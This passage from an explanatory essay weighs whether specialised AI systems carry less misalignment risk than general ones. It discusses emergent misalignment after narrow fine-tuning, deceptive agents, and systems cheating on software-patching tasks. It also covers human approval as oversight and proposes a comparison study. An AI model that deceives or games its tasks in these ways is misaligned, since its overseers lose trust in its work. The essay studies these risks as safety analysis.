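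Narrow fine-tuning therefore gives a general model a new skill or habit rather than turning it into a specialised system, and it may change the model's behaviour in areas the lab has no reason to check. So a lab should test a fine-tuned model such as GPT-Rosalind on questions outside the life sciences as well as on biology. Most fine-tuning uses harmless material, so effects as strong as those in Betley and colleagues' experiment are probably uncommon.

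The hypothetical lab has more reason to worry, because it will probably build its security tool by fine-tuning a general model, and the training data will be full of flawed code. The comparison with the security class suggests that the lab should make the purpose clear in every example, for example by having the user ask for the flaw and the assistant explain it.

The lab's risk estimate of 0.0003 for the tool may also be too low. If it left out misalignment, and misalignment adds 0.0002, the tool's score falls from 4.5 to 2.5. The combined risk of the tool, the vetted agent and the hosted protein model then rises from 0.00096 to 0.00116, above the lab's limit of 0.001.

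Having a person approve every patch might cut the added risk by 90%, to 0.00002. The three projects' combined risk would then be 0.00098, back within the limit. If the slower process reduced the tool's benefit of 8 by a tenth, their combined score would be 25.7, compared with 26.7 before the lab considered misalignment. That loss is small, but Gwern's argument suggests it would grow as the tool got faster.

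### Joining specialised systems together

Drexler meant his services to be combined. In a 2018 talk at EA Global, a conference for people interested in effective charity, he said that a comprehensive set of AI services is itself a general kind of artificial intelligence. It would produce agents, among other things, but would not need a single agent to run the whole set. Drexler accepts that such services would bring many risks of their own, since people could misuse them or use them to build dangerous agents. He calls for more research on how to keep agent-like behaviour from emerging.

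The danger of combining specialised systems probably depends on what coordinates them. Suppose a lab has separate systems for searching the web, writing code, sending messages and making payments. If a fixed program passes work between them in a set order, no part has both broad skills and the freedom to choose its next step. People can also inspect what passes from one system to the next.

If a general language model decides which specialised systems to call and when, the combined system has all the properties that specialised systems lack in the original argument. The language model has broad skills and may know about its own situation, and the specialised systems let it act. Agents already run biological tools this way. A lab that combines systems like this has built a general agent, and should give it the same tests and limits as any other.

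A set of tools can also cause trouble without any agent in charge. Gwern gives the example of navigation apps such as Google Maps and Waze, which show each driver the fastest route but leave the driving to them. When thousands of drivers follow similar advice, they change the traffic and can make everyone's journey slower. Testing the app with one driver wouldn't reveal this.

The work of joining specialised systems together favours safety, because a lab has to build each connection and decide what may pass through it. The lab can leave out a payment system if the job doesn't need one. With a general agent, the lab starts from a system that can do almost anything and has to work out what to forbid.

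### The missing comparison

The evidence that specialised systems lower the risk of misalignment is mostly indirect. AlphaFold hasn't shown deceptive behaviour, but it does a completely different job from the agents that have. To separate the effect of specialising from the effect of the job, researchers would have to give specialised and general systems the same task, tools and permissions, and compare how often each does something it shouldn't.

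Researchers could test this by comparing three systems on patching software: one trained only on code, a general model with extra training on code, and the same general model instructed to only patch software. They would run each system both with and without a person approving its actions. All three would need the same kind of reward and the same amount of safety training, since Gray Swan's results suggest that differences in these can have a very large effect. No study of this kind seems to exist.

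A fair comparison of how often specialised and general systems cheat requires systems that are about equally good at the task. A weak system may cheat less because it doesn't know how, or more because it can't succeed honestly. But general models have overtaken specialised ones at programming, so a strong system trained only on code may be hard to build.

The comparison would also need many runs. If the general model cheated 0.8% of the time and the specialised one half as often, researchers would need about 5,800 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, far more than AISI's 475 per model. Even a system that never cheated in 475 runs could have a true cheating rate of 0.6%.
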